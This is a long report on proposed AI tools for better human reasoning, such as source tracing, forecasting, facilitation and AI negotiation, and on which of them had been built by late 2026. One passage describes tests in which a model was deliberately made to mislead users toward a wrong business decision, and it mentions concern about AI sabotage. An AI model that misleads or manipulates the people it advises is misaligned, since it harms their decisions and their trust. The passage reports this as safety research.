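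Next, the system would follow the citations for the 30% figure. In this invented case, the article links to a newspaper, the newspaper relies on a campaign group's leaflet, and the leaflet cites a consultant's report. The report estimated that the centre could draw up to 30% of *one pumping station's capacity* on the hottest days. The leaflet replaced the station's capacity with the county's water, and the newspaper changed "could" to "does", possibly without anyone lying.

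Some sources don't say where they got a figure. If a second newspaper printed the same 30% a day later in nearly the same words, the system would infer that it had probably copied the first. Otherwise, repeated claims can look like independent confirmation. Suppose a newspaper is three times as likely to print the figure if it is true as if it is false. A reader who starts at 50% should move to 75% after seeing it in one newspaper. Four newspapers that had each independently checked the figure would justify about 99%, but four that copied the same leaflet would still justify only 75%.

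Circular sourcing is worse because it is harder to detect. In 2008 an American student added a made-up nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Newspapers repeated the name, and Wikipedia later cited one of them as the source. A program that only followed links from Wikipedia would stop at the newspaper, which never mentioned Wikipedia. To detect the circle, it would have to compare dated versions and find that the name first appeared in an edit with no source.

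Forethought would then score the claim by the quality of the sources at each level, marking it down for circular citations and known conflicts of interest. For instance, the report would count for less if the data centre's owner paid the consultant. Chatbot answers without sources would get little trust, which might encourage developers to make answers traceable. A reader who hovered over the 30% would see either the whole tree of sources or a one-screen "trust digest". The digest might show that the figure comes from a single estimate of a possible peak and that nobody has published a measurement.

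### How errors add up

Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to building this now, but it warns that errors could accumulate when models work on the output of other models. It gives no error rates, so the ones below are only an illustration. To follow one link, the system has to pick out the claim, identify the document cited, find the right passage and judge whether the passage supports the claim. The 30% figure is three links from its origin, so tracing it takes twelve steps. If errors are independent and any one of them spoils the trace, the chance of getting the whole trace right is:

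| Accuracy of each step | One link (4 steps) | Three links (12 steps) | Five links (20 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 54% | 36% |
| 99% | 96% | 89% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 98% |

A system that gets 19 steps out of 20 right would therefore trace the statistic correctly only about half the time.

A second model could check each step. If it caught and corrected 80% of the errors, accuracy per step would rise from 95% to 99%, and the three-link trace would be right 89% of the time. If it tended to make the same mistakes as the first model and caught only 40%, the trace would be right 69% of the time. Some errors are easier to notice than others. A program that opens the wrong document will usually find no matching passage and can report that. A program that misreads "up to 30% of one station's capacity" as support for the article's claim will produce a convincing tree with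 a false link.

Sharing the results spreads errors further but also makes them easier to fix. If a thousand articles cite the consultant's report and the shared database contains a wrong reading of it, all thousand traces are wrong until somebody objects, but one correction then fixes them all. For this reason, Forethought would let people endorse or dispute individual links. The method works best for famous documents, which have many readers, and worst for obscure ones, such as a report about one county.

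Sharing also saves money. If every document cites five sources for a claim, tracing the claim back three levels means reading 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 documents. At 10,000 tokens each and $5 per million tokens, that costs $7.75, which is too much for one reader's passing curiosity but cheap if thousands of people use the result.

### Why earlier projects failed

Goldhaber and Sourbut warn that some earlier projects were premature and overambitious. Project Xanadu is probably the most famous example. Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", began it in 1960. He wanted links that ran both ways, as Drexler did in his 1987 essay, and quotations that stayed connected to the original, so that a reader could always see the passage in context. The software company Autodesk funded the work from 1988 to 1992, but the programmers didn't finish a product. In the meantime the World Wide Web arrived. Its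 one-way links broke whenever somebody moved a page, but anyone could put up a page without waiting for a better system.

Language models remove one of Xanadu's difficulties. Xanadu could track connections only if people wrote and published inside it, whereas a model can reconstruct many of them from documents already on the web. But builders would still be tempted to perfect a large design before releasing any of it. Forethought sees the same danger in provenance tracing, which makes most sense at scale, so its builders would get little early feedback on their choices. It recommends starting with parts that are useful alone, such as a program that splits documents into claims, or a version of Wikipedia that records where more of its claims come from. Builders could also test rules for scoring trust against experts' judgements before anyone relies on the rules.

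Arbital, a website that Alexei Andreev, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others started in the mid-2010s, first offered explanations of mathematics that adjusted to what the reader already knew. It then turned to debate, with pages for individual claims where readers could record how likely they thought each claim was. Too few people wrote for it or argued on it, and the team gave up in 2017.

A language model can now write the explanations and fill in the claims, so a project like Arbital need not fail for lack of volunteers. But plenty of content doesn't guarantee quality or readers. Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia that Elon Musk's company xAI produces with AI, has many articles, but Sourbut's *Citations needed* (2026) calls it mostly a vanity project, with too little thought given to checking its claims, and considers it less useful than Wikipedia. Arbital's other problem also remains, which is that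 people prefer to argue where their friends and opponents already are.

The assessment layer also has a cautionary example in Rootclaim. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, the entrepreneur Saar Wilf has been developing it since 2016 to escape normal human bias. Rootclaim applies Bayesian reasoning, the mathematics of how much each piece of evidence should change a probability, to disputed questions. In early 2024 Wilf tested the method in a $100,000 debate about the origin of COVID-19. His opponent, Peter Miller, argued that the virus had spread naturally from animals. According to FLF's *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs*, two expert judges ruled decisively for Miller after more than 15 hours of argument.

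Six independent Bayesian analyses of the same evidence differed by 23 orders of magnitude. Small disagreements can grow that large because the method multiplies them. Two analysts who differ tenfold on each of 23 pieces of evidence, always in the same direction, end up that far apart. An AI model could fill in such numbers in seconds, but they would be just as arbitrary. Goldhaber and Sourbut seem right to blame rigid probabilities for the failure of some earlier tools and to keep such probabilities out of the stack's shared layers.

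Rootclaim thinks it lost the COVID debate partly because the format favoured the debater who had memorised more. A good map of the evidence would remove that advantage, so the debate supports building the lower layers, even though it is discouraging about the top one.

### What existed by late 2026

Nobody had built the whole stack by late 2026, but there were prototypes of parts of it, some developed independently of the essay. *UF student hackers enter Plato's cave for first place win* (University of Florida, 2025) describes a small version of the inference layer that won students a hackathon in November 2025, a month before the essay appeared. Their software breaks a document into claims, sends AI agents to check them online and displays the result as a flowchart.

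FLF's main effort was a contest that it announced in June 2026, with about $200,000 in prizes. Entrants had to show how AI could build reliable knowledge bases that other people could check and extend. FLF chose three test cases that are hard in different ways:

- The origin of COVID-19 is a bitter dispute with a huge record.
- The question whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth is practically settled, so the task is to show what the reassuring answer depends on.
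- Whether eggs are good to eat is so vague that much of the work lies in deciding what to ask.

Judges would also try the methods on other cases, because infrastructure has to work on topics besides eggs. FLF said it hoped to use the results in its own decisions.

One entrant, Bruce Lewis, develops HowTruthful, a website that gives each statement a page with a five-point truth rating and a list of pros and cons. Each pro or con has its own page of the same kind, so readers can examine the reasons behind it. In *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest*, Lewis (2026) reported in November that he had won the minimum prize. The prize shows that the judges saw promise in the idea, but it is not evidence that anyone outside the contest uses the site.

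The HowTruthful entry *Copy of my FLF epistemic case study competition* shows roughly how much human work remained. An early version of the AI tool produced an imperfect map of the arguments about eggs, and the tool's maker repaired one branch by hand and rated the evidence himself. He spent another week improving the tool before mapping the black-hole question, and the COVID map took a long collaboration with Claude. That much work is acceptable for three demonstrations but would be far too slow for the thousands of ordinary claims that people meet in the news, where nobody will repair the maps by hand.

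The series has advanced slowly too. Goldhaber and Sourbut promised later essays on specific technologies, the groups already building them, and distribution. Sourbut had listed no second part by early May 2026, and Goldhaber had left FLF by the time of the contest. *Citations needed*, which Sourbut wrote the week after the contest opened, mainly explains why he thinks the work matters. When a reader asked whether he had considered that such tools might not become popular, he answered that this was probably the biggest concern. He wrote that people ignore a thousand tools for every popular one, though Wikipedia and Elicit show that success is possible. If the public isn't interested, he would settle for researchers and analysts who already want well-sourced background.

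The stack could also reach people through AI assistants, which could consult the shared maps each time they answered a question, without users installing anything. By one reader's estimate, about 30% of people use an ad blocker, though almost everybody dislikes ads, so even fewer would probably install a browser extension that displays sources. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence* makes a similar proposal for "canonicity systems", which would give AI systems a common, readable body of knowledge to reason from. Adoption would then depend on a few AI companies instead of millions of readers. Those companies would also decide which maps their assistants consult, and users who never open the sources wouldn't notice if the companies chose badly.

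## How the agendas compare, and how each expects to change anything

The epistemic stack and Forethought's provenance tracing are nearly the same proposal, and the six agendas overlap elsewhere too. In this table, "main" marks work central to an agenda, "yes" marks a proposed tool or project, and "brief" marks a passing mention.

| Type of tool | Ought | Collective Intelligence Project | AI Objectives Institute | Finnveden | Forethought | Epistemic stack |
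|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | brief | – | – | main | yes | – |
| Fact-checking and source tracing | yes | – | – | yes | yes | main |
| Argument analysis | main | – | brief | yes | yes | main |
| Personal advice | brief | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| Facilitation and public input | – | main | main | – | yes | brief |
| Negotiation | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Verifying agreements | – | – | – | brief | yes | – |
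| Tests of AI systems | – | yes | – | yes | yes | – |
| Legislation | – | – | – | main | brief | – |

Forethought, which lists nineteen tools, has an entry in every row. Argument analysis appears in five columns, although the AI Objectives Institute only sorts people's claims and doesn't assess them. Four agendas include checking claims against their sources. Finnveden and Forethought both want AI to help with philosophy.

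Several ideas appear in only one agenda. Forethought proposes AI negotiators, arbitrators and confidential auditors. Finnveden wants laws against harmful persuasion and a research organisation modelled on GiveWell. The Collective Intelligence Project's company with capped returns and the AI Objectives Institute's formal model for checking plans also appear in no other agenda.

None of the six agendas plans to collect new evidence. In the town with the bad water, a tracing tool could show that nobody had published a measurement of the data centre's water use, and a briefing tool might suggest making one, but somebody would still have to pay a hydrologist to do it. The agendas also don't call for a law requiring platforms to allow outside tools, although Forethought expects platforms to resist add-ons that filter their feeds.

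### How independent the lists are

Each set of Forethought's sketches thanks Deger Turan, formerly of the AI Objectives Institute, as well as Stuhlmüller, Finnveden and Goldhaber, so people from four of the other five agendas advised on them. Finnveden is also a Forethought research affiliate. Forethought's page on Oly Sourbut, Goldhaber's co-author, lists Sourbut as a writer of two sets of sketches, including the one with provenance tracing. The four entries for source tracing may therefore draw heavily on one long-running discussion among these people.

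The Collective Intelligence Project comes closest to an outside view. Its founders, Siddarth, Huang and Wang, came to the subject through democratic control of technology. When they launched the project, they invited the effective altruism community (people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI) to collaborate, and said they expected "productive worldview disagreements". Its agreement with Forethought on the need for better facilitation and public tests of AI systems is therefore somewhat more significant. The project isn't fully separate, though, since some of its people have written a paper with people from the AI Objectives Institute.

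The agendas differ more in their reasons for expecting tools to help. They give five arguments, and some agendas use several. In the lists below, a note marks the step with the least evidence.

### Better decisions by a few powerful people

Finnveden's argument about unforced errors takes this route, as do Forethought's forecasting and briefing tools:

1. Developers build an AI adviser that is better than the advice leaders get now.
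2. Leaders have it when they face an important decision.
3. They trust it on the questions where it deserves trust.
4. They act on its advice even when the advice is unwelcome. *(least evidence)*
5. The decision is better for other people too, and not only for the leaders.

The forecasting contests support step 1, at least for questions about the next few months, but the history of human forecasting is less encouraging about step 4. The forum post *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* argues that every decision already contains an unspoken prediction, so a forecast must compete with a habit people don't notice. A mayor who has decided to build a treatment plant already assumes it will work, and may treat a 60% forecast as an interruption.

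In his August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden guesses that forecasting methods help, but not enough for a good forecaster with no experience in a profession to beat the people in it. Professions have therefore faced little pressure to change.

Excellent advice would make a leader with bad aims more dangerous. Finnveden suggests that AI companies, governments and opposition parties may need to get strong advisers at about the same time, so that they can check one another.

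### Incentives for honesty across society

Forethought's sketches for collective epistemics, and to some extent the epistemic stack, are meant to change how people behave when they make public claims:

1. Developers make it cheap to check a claim or somebody's record.
2. The results reach a large part of the audience.
3. The audience punishes people who mislead it. *(least evidence)*
4. Public figures mislead less.
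5. Society notices dangers sooner, and manipulating people becomes a harder way to gain power.

Community Notes provides evidence for steps 1 and 2 on one platform. Posts with notes were also deleted more often, which is a little evidence for step 4. Twitter's own survey gave some reason to doubt step 3.

This route needs wide adoption. In the earlier example, a lie gains 10 points; suppose the liar loses 30 if the whole audience sees it exposed. If 2% of the audience has installed a checking tool, the loss is 0.6, so lying is still the better choice. The correction has to reach more than a third of the audience before honesty is better. But if one of those 2% is a reporter whose story reaches 40% of the audience, the loss rises to 12. A few well-placed users can therefore partly make up for low adoption.

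### Capabilities arriving in a safer order

Forethought's general case for building protective tools early runs like this:

1. Builders or funders choose a protective application and find out what is delaying it.
2. They remove the delay, for example by collecting data.
3. The application arrives months earlier than it otherwise would have. *(least evidence)*
4. People are using it before the danger arrives.
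5. It prevents or limits the harm.

Step 3 is hard to test because nobody can know when someone else would have built the same tool. Builders could at least write down beforehand when they expect a competitor to appear. If a similar product comes out three weeks after theirs, they probably gained very little time. If none has appeared after two years, either they gained a lot of time or there was no demand for the tool.

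Some tools may find few users until they are very good. For its strategic tools, Forethought suggests building components and a track record in the meantime, so that the finished tools are ready sooner once AI models improve enough. This makes sense for forecasting, where a record can accumulate for years, but it helps less with tools whose components become obsolete with each new model.

### Demonstrations that attract larger investors

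Finnveden calls this the indirect strategy, and Ought hoped for something similar when it built Elicit:

1. A small team builds an impressive demonstration or a good test.
2. People in AI companies and governments see it.
3. It changes what they expect from AI. *(least evidence)*
4. They invest in better tools, or demand more openness from AI companies that may soon understand much more than anyone else.
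5. The larger effort produces advice that people can use and check.

A small team on this route loses little if a rich company later overtakes it, provided the team's demonstration has already persuaded somebody. The team may also earn a reputation that makes its later work easier to trust.

The two clearest examples so far, Elicit and the experiment with a public constitution, had modest effects on AI developers at best. Anthropic did add a principle to Claude's list, but its staff had helped run the experiment, so this doesn't show that a demonstration can persuade a company that wasn't already interested.

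In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests starting such projects inside AI companies, or at least consulting their staff, so that someone inside is ready to continue the work if outsiders can no longer keep up.

### Legitimate collective control of AI

The Collective Intelligence Project and the AI Objectives Institute take this route. Applied to an AI system, it is roughly:

1. Organisers ask a broad sample of people what they want from the system.
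2. A tool turns the answers into a statement that the participants recognise as their own.
3. A company or government with power over the system accepts a duty to follow the statement. *(least evidence)*
4. It changes the system.
5. People see the result and can change their minds.

Writing about a 2023 event with the founders, OpenAI listed turning public input into actual outcomes as one of the considerable practical difficulties. The Collective Intelligence Project similarly writes on its Mozilla Data Collective page that oversight "exists in principle, but usable leverage remains limited". None of the assemblies in its roadmap produced decisions that a company had to follow.

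Agendas that seek better decisions define success differently from those that seek legitimate control. Suppose a well-informed public voted, by a fair procedure, to release a powerful AI system that most safety researchers thought too risky. Someone who wants better decisions would count this as a failure, while someone who wants legitimate control might regret the choice but would have to accept it. The two aims support each other only as long as a well-informed public tends to choose what the researchers think is wise.

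### Few people look for these tools

Forethought says that many of its tools for collective epistemics are most valuable if they benefit a lot of people, but that most people won't care enough to look for them.

The problem is worst for the honesty route, which needs a large audience. An adviser to governments needs only a few users, and a demonstration has to impress only a few viewers. Organisers of a public assembly can recruit participants, so their difficulty is finding an authority that will listen.

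The need for trust also makes adoption harder, especially for personal advisers that read a user's messages. Forethought suggests that "catching silly mistakes" might be a better way to present a guardian angel than "enhancing human judgement", because people could find the tool paternalistic. To get around the adoption problem, Forethought suggests starting with people who urgently need the tool, building it into platforms that people already use, giving it to experts who inform others, or letting other software draw on it.

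### What has spread, and why

Elicit is the best example of starting with eager users, since it does part of a tedious job that reviewers have to do anyway. But success in a niche doesn't always lead to wider use, and most published evidence of Elicit's use still comes from health research.

Some niches are less eager for these tools than they look. Companies that worry about wars and sanctions should want better forecasts, but Parkin's *We Let the Data Do the Work* describes a market that is slow to buy and dominated by well-funded firms. He writes that clients prefer authoritative narratives to ranges of probabilities, and polished memos to causal diagrams. A start-up also has to show that it does meaningfully better than an ordinary language model.

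Building tools into platforms has worked best. Community Notes has reached more people than any other tool close to these proposals, and readers see it without doing anything. It also had a powerful advocate inside the company in Keith Coleman, who says in *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, that he ran all of Twitter's consumer product development before he turned to the notes. By contrast, Robin Hanson's backlinks button, an outsider's idea, didn't survive the next version of Netscape.

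Other large platforms have since adopted similar systems as an alternative to professional fact-checkers. This suggests that platforms adopt a tool when it solves a problem of their own. An aligned recommender would instead create a problem for a company that sells advertising. Forethought also hopes that an "epistemic guardian angel" could have a mass market, as antivirus software does. But Windows has included its own antivirus program since 2012, so that comparison also suggests that platforms have an advantage in distributing such tools.

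Forethought compares tools for expert users to weather satellites. Almost nobody looks at satellite data, yet many people get better forecasts because of it. But organisations rarely adopt a tool just because it would benefit them. Forethought points out that a particular person has to stake their reputation and the organisation's resources on it, so builders should work out who that person might be and what they would want.

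Elicit may have spread more easily than forecasting because a researcher who uses it saves their own time, while a manager who brings in a forecasting tool takes the blame if it fails and may also create a record of how often the managers were wrong.

Automatic tools may also remove something that experts value. A reader of Forethought's newsletter with experience in scenario planning wrote that the main benefit of such planning often comes from getting the relevant people in a room to think about the future for a while. The reader doubted that people often read the finished scenarios. If a system produced them automatically, decision-makers might lose the skill of imagining possible futures and consider fewer options. Having the group write its own scenarios before seeing the system's could keep that benefit.

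There is less evidence on letting other software use the tools. Forethought proposes supplying AI systems with maps of claims and sources in fields where errors have serious consequences. But AI assistants can already search the web, so a developer would have to find that the maps made answers measurably better, or equally good for less money, before adopting them. Nobody building the stack has yet published such a comparison. It would need only a set of questions with known answers and one assistant, run with and without the maps.

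The market may drive some adoption of coordination tools, since Forethought expects businesses to pay for faster facilitation, negotiation, arbitration and matchmaking. Forethought is less hopeful about governments, which face less commercial pressure, and about diplomacy, where the stakes may be highest and adoption slowest. Confidential monitoring may need a large investment before anyone benefits, and many of the benefits go to people who wouldn't pay for it.

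Some of these tools could be expensive to run, so a fertiliser company might have an AI negotiator while the town council bargaining with it over the wells still relies on volunteers and evening meetings.

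## Which proposals were built, 2022 to 2026

Some large companies already use AI to negotiate. In 2021 the retailer Walmart began using a chatbot from the start-up Pactum to bargain with some of its suppliers, about five years before Forethought published its sketch of automated negotiation. Only Walmart has an AI negotiating for it in those talks, and there is no neutral mediator, so the chatbot covers perhaps half of the sketch. The sketch also had no influence on the chatbot. Anyone tracing what became of the lists by Finnveden, Forethought and the Future of Life Foundation therefore has to ask separately how far each tool got and why somebody built it.

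### How far a tool got, and why

A scale with five steps covers the first question:

- *No trace*: nobody is known to have a working version.
- *Prototype*: a version has run at least once, if only for an audience.
- *Maintained*: somebody is still fixing or extending it six months later.
- *Used by outsiders*: people who neither built it nor paid for it use it for their own purposes.
- *Adopted by an institution*: a company, court or government has made it part of its normal work.

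This section uses three grades to describe whether a list led a builder to make a tool. A builder acted *because of* a list if the builder says so, or if the tool was built in response to a call that repeats the list's proposal. A builder *knew* if they were familiar with the list or the people who wrote it, but give another reason for building the tool, or none. A builder worked *independently* if the tool came before the list, or if the builder had no connection with these circles.

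Elicit and Talk to the City both have outside users, but the groups that proposed them also built them, so these tools provide no evidence about whether a published list leads anyone else to build something.

### Eight hours with a list of ideas

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Raymond Douglas and Ben Goldhaber prepared the outline with Honest Friend and Crux Finder for a one-day hackathon that Elicit and Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, held in early 2025. According to Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, about 40 people took part, judges assessed nine projects, and three winners split $10,000.

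One winner, Symphronesis, finds comments that dispute part of a post on the forum LessWrong and highlights the disputed passage. A reader can point at the highlight and jump to the comment. It applies Drexler's old idea of showing criticism beside the claim to a single website. Finnveden, who was there, thought it unfortunate that the builder had picked the site that already supported this best.

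Another winning team had language models look for errors serious enough to justify retracting a published paper. The models had to rely on the paper's reasoning, not on clues such as its reputation. Austin Chen of Manifund was pleased that the team ran the program on 100 papers, because such demonstrations usually show one or two cases that went well.

The third winner, Squaretable, helps people make decisions. For the town's treatment plant, it would suggest options, factors such as cost and reliability, a weight for each factor, and a value for each option on each factor. Ordinary code then adds up the scores, so a user can change a weight and see how the totals change. Its builder didn't seem to think the model's suggestions were very good.

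Four of the nine teams explained why they had built their project, and none of them mentioned the outline. Panda Smith, of the retraction project, works at Elicit and had long read blogs about the quality of science. Campbell Hutcheson, who made Symphronesis, wanted to see whether AI makes it practical to write software for one person's taste. Tilman Bayer's project resembles Crux Finder: he used a model to find the cruxes in a weekly New York Times debate between two columnists. He said he wanted to find out whether this technique, which is popular on LessWrong, would work on political debates meant for a general audience.

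Only one entry has a clear link to the outline, and it is the best-documented case of somebody taking up a listed idea. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote a page of instructions that made GPT-4.5 argue back instead of flattering him. The evidence for the link is a remark by Chen, an organiser, who credited him with "directly trying something out of the Owen's spec". Habryka found the result imperfect but much better than his earlier attempts to argue with language models.

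Manifund acknowledged several shortcomings. The organisers had hoped for 15 to 20 submissions, and they weren't sure they had made good use of the outline. Its categories may have confused people, since one participant asked whether projects had to fit them. Two of the three prizes went to teams from Elicit, one of the hosts, and the organisers saw no clear way for the projects to reach users.

The event also drew on a very small pool of people. Chen guessed that nearly everyone who cared about the field might be in the room, and Finnveden, Gooen, Goldhaber and Turan all attended. Most attendees were already convinced of the field's value, so an idea's success there is weak evidence that it would persuade anyone else.

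Almost all the entries were tools for a single user. The exception was Artificial Collective Intelligence, a consensus-finding site in the style of Polis, and even there language models acted as extra participants. Nobody built a negotiator, an arbitrator or a monitor for agreements. Such tools need at least two parties and someone they all trust, which is hard to arrange in eight hours.

In his opening speech, Stuhlmüller asked how builders could tell a tool that improves people's thinking from "a fun UI with knobs to play with". The uptake scale does not make this distinction, because a tool can reach the top step without improving its users' thinking.

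### Twelve weeks with a stipend

The Future of Life Foundation's job advertisement, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, invited entrepreneurs and people early in their careers from anywhere in the world to apply for a fellowship in the summer of 2025. Fellows would write roadmaps and build prototypes. At the end, the foundation would invite them to present their work to potential funders, including itself, and it hoped to help some of them start new organisations.

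Deep Future, an AI agent for scenario planning, is the project with the fullest public account. In Squishy Computer's *Deep Future*, a newsletter post, its builder describes the method, which goes roughly like this for the town:

1. Fix a question with a date, such as where the town's drinking water will come from in 2036.
2. Search for forces that are already changing the situation, such as droughts, fertiliser prices and stricter limits on nitrate, and for the people and organisations involved.
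3. Rank the forces by impact and uncertainty, and look for feedback loops between them.
4. Cross two important, uncertain forces. If the nitrate limit may or may not tighten and the droughts may or may not get worse, there are four scenarios.
5. Describe each scenario, list early signs that it is happening, and look for plans that would work in most of the four.

A plan that copes fairly well with all four futures may be better for the town than one that is ideal for a single future. Deep Future's builder says the aim is to explore what could happen, not to predict it. Forethought's scenario tool, by contrast, would simulate events hundreds of times and report how likely each outcome is. Deep Future therefore depends less on a "game master" model getting the odds right, but it also produces fewer claims that anyone could later check.

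The builder claims that the agent does several days' strategic analysis in about fifteen minutes, but concedes that an experienced facilitator gets better results. At the time of the post, Deep Future had a waiting list and a limited number of "founding partners". Some months after the fellowship, a reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether anyone was working on scenario planning on tap, and the reply pointed to Deep Future's website. Squishy Computer gives no user numbers, so the safest rating for Deep Future is a prototype that may become more.

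The builder attributes the tool to the foundation's support, a long-standing interest in using AI to speed up decisions, and methods that go back to the American military and the RAND Corporation in the Cold War. Forethought's sketch of scenario planning came out on 10 February 2026, four months after the fellowship ended, so any influence would have run from the tool to the sketch.

Other fellowship projects included an AI writer for Community Notes and a survey run with Polis. Both depended on access granted by people outside the fellowship. X lets AI systems submit notes, and Polis had been open to anyone for years. Chord, a service that helps groups reach decisions, also seems to have come out of the fellowship. Forethought cites it in the April 2026 sketches as evidence that fast facilitation is already practical, so this tool also existed before the sketch.

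Several of the 2025 projects have continued, according to Forethought's newsletter, but it was still uncertain whether there would be another fellowship. A reader who had looked at the fellows' presentations asked whether people would trust the AI models behind these tools not to be subtly biased. The reply was that distrust of the models might still hold some applications back, and that tests of AI honesty were part of the answer. The reader agreed that such tests were important, but feared that half the people the projects needed would think the models biased to the left and the other half to the right, even if the models were perfectly fair. The reader therefore wanted every project to use a new model whose training data was all public. A new model would cost far more than a twelve-week fellow could afford, and it would probably be worse than the commercial ones.

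### The contest as a direct link

The foundation's 2026 contest on the epistemic stack comes closest to showing that a proposal caused people to build something. The entrants' maps of the arguments about COVID-19, black holes and eggs would probably not exist without the contest, since few people would choose these three subjects together.

In his account of winning a $5,000 prize, Bruce Lewis also links his entry to the contest. But he already had his website, HowTruthful, so the contest explains only the new maps and perhaps some improvements to the site. The effect of Goldhaber and Sourbut's essay is also hard to separate from that of the prize money. The essay alone had drawn few visible builders in the six months before the contest, and a contest with the same prizes and a dull description might have drawn many of the same entrants.

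### Tools that arrived without the lists

Most of the working tools did not originate in the published agendas. AI facilitation is one example. OpenAI's *democratic inputs*, a page of code and reports, lists projects from ten teams that the company paid to develop ways for the public to help govern AI. The teams presented their work to OpenAI in September 2023, four months before Finnveden published his project lists.

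One of the ten, a Harvard group including Ariel Procaccia and Sara Fish, worked on *generative social choice*. A language model drafts statements from people's opinions, and a procedure then picks a small set of them so that every large enough group with a shared view gets a statement it supports. If 1,000 residents receive ten statements, a group of 100 who agree is large enough to get one. That would protect the 100 scattered opponents of the treatment plant, whose objection could be lost if the town combined small tables' statements step by step. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine followed in 2024, and Forethought cites it as an existing version of what Forethought wanted.

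The same happened with context notes. *Beyond Community Notes* (September 2025) reviews several systems that platforms had already modelled on X's notes. Three months later, Forethought suggested looking for other platforms that might want something similar. Baxter and colleagues at X had run the notes since 2021, years before anyone sketched extending them to the web. X also thought of automating the writing of notes without an outside list of proposals.

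AI arbitration was also under way before Forethought published its sketch. In September 2025 the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely on paper, with a human arbitrator checking the decision. Seven months later, Forethought's sketch recommended beginning with easier cases and working with a firm that already offers arbitration, and the association's project already did both.

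Two of Finnveden's proposals also have close counterparts. One is a test in which one team makes an AI adviser subtly misleading and others use it without knowing. In October 2024 Anthropic published an experiment in which people made a business decision with help from a model that researchers had told to push them towards the wrong choice. More aggressive versions swayed people more but also made them suspicious. Finnveden's list had been public for nine months, so Anthropic's researchers could have read it, but the company's worry about sabotage by its own models was reason enough to run the test.

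His other proposal was a law against harmful persuasion. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban took effect in February 2025, and the Commission's first draft of the Act dates from 2021. The Act doesn't include Finnveden's more specific rule that a campaign's chatbot must take the same position with every voter.

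ForecastBench is the hardest project to trace to a proposal. It generates many of its questions automatically and scores them, much as Finnveden proposed, and outside developers enter their systems. It appeared in September 2024, a month after his essay recommended such work. That is too short a time to build a benchmark, but its makers could have seen his January list. Forethought proposed a platform for generating forecasting questions again in February 2026, when ForecastBench had been running for over a year. Forethought may have wanted many more questions or a wider range. The same sketch mentions existing attempts to train models on text that stops at a long-ago date, another method that interested Finnveden.

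### The record by late 2026

| Proposal | Listed by | Furthest known point | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written context notes | Forethought | Adopted by X, for X only | Independent |
| Context notes for any website | Forethought | Prototype for one forum | People who knew the authors |
| Ratings of public figures' reliability | Forethought | Prototypes, before the sketch | Unclear |
| Tests of AI flattery and bias | Forethought | Adopted by some AI developers | Independent |
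| Tracing claims to their sources | Forethought, the foundation | Prototypes | The contest for some, independent for others |
| Automatic forecasting questions | Finnveden, Forethought | Used by outsiders | Unclear |
| Deliberately misleading AI advisers as a test | Finnveden | Prototype at Anthropic | Unclear |
| Law against manipulative AI | Finnveden | Adopted by the EU, in another form | Independent |
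| Scenario planning | Forethought | Prototype | The fellowship, before the sketch |
| Fast facilitation | Forethought | Prototype and at least one service | Before the sketch |
| Automated negotiation | Forethought | Adopted by Walmart, for one side | Independent |
| Arbitration | Forethought | Adopted by an arbitration body, with human review | Independent |
| AI research organisation modelled on GiveWell | Finnveden | No trace | – |

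The tools that got furthest were mostly developed independently of the lists and their authors, and each solved a problem for an organisation that could use it immediately. Walmart had more suppliers than its buyers could negotiate with, and X wanted notes to appear sooner. Nearly all the entries influenced by the lists or their authors are prototypes.

"Adopted" also overstates what happened to several sketches, because institutions took only the parts that suited them. X automated the writing of notes but kept them on its own site, and Walmart's suppliers got no delegate of their own. Both companies left out the part that Forethought cared about most, which would serve people other than the tool's owner.

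### Proposals that nobody seems to have taken up

Finnveden proposed an organisation that would investigate important questions with the best available AI. It was one of his two favourite ideas, but it has no obvious counterpart. Many research groups use AI, and forecasting start-ups sell reports, but they don't publish their reasoning in a form that critics can check question by question, as GiveWell does. No country seems to have adopted his proposed consistency rule for campaign chatbots.

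No one appears to have taken on the full version of two of the sketched tools, confidential monitoring and the guardian angel that would watch for mistakes across a person's whole digital life. Companies do sell parts of both, and email programs, for example, have warned people about forgotten attachments for years.

"No trace" is the least certain rating on the scale. A bank could have a guardian angel for its traders without disclosing it, and small projects disappear when their web addresses lapse. No search can fully confirm the rating, and one public example would overturn it.

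### What the record can show about cause

A list of nineteen tools covers so much ground that many new projects will match it by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that builders start 40 projects a year in this area and a third of them fall under one of Forethought's headings. About 13 would match even if nobody had read the sketches. An increase of three, to 16, in the year after publication would be smaller than the ordinary random variation between two such years, which is about five.

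Even a large increase could have another cause, since better models make every kind of tool easier to build. A fairer test would compare the listed kinds of tool with similar kinds that the lists left out. If the number of projects doubled for the listed kinds but grew by only a fifth for the others, the lists would be a plausible explanation, though their authors may simply be good at guessing what people will build next.

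Builders' own statements are better evidence, but builders have reasons to slant them. Applicants to the Future of Life Foundation benefit from mentioning its ideas, while start-ups benefit from telling investors that their ideas are original. A statement made before any funding was available would be stronger evidence than either.

An unusual detail shared by a tool and a sketch can also suggest that the tool's builder read the sketch. Many people could independently think of rating commentators on their predictions, but fewer would add a counter for how often each commentator deletes old posts, as Forethought suggests. Similarity in the main design is much weaker evidence. X's note writer predicts which notes people will find helpful, as in Forethought's sketch, but that sketch had taken X as its starting point.

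All these methods miss influence that can't be traced in a tool. For example, an engineer might read a sketch and join a company that does similar work. Forethought wanted the series to help people imagine such technology as well as to encourage builders, and a record of tools would not include readers who only imagined it.

### How young the sketches are

Forethought's sketches are also very recent. By November 2026 the oldest were eleven months old and the newest seven.

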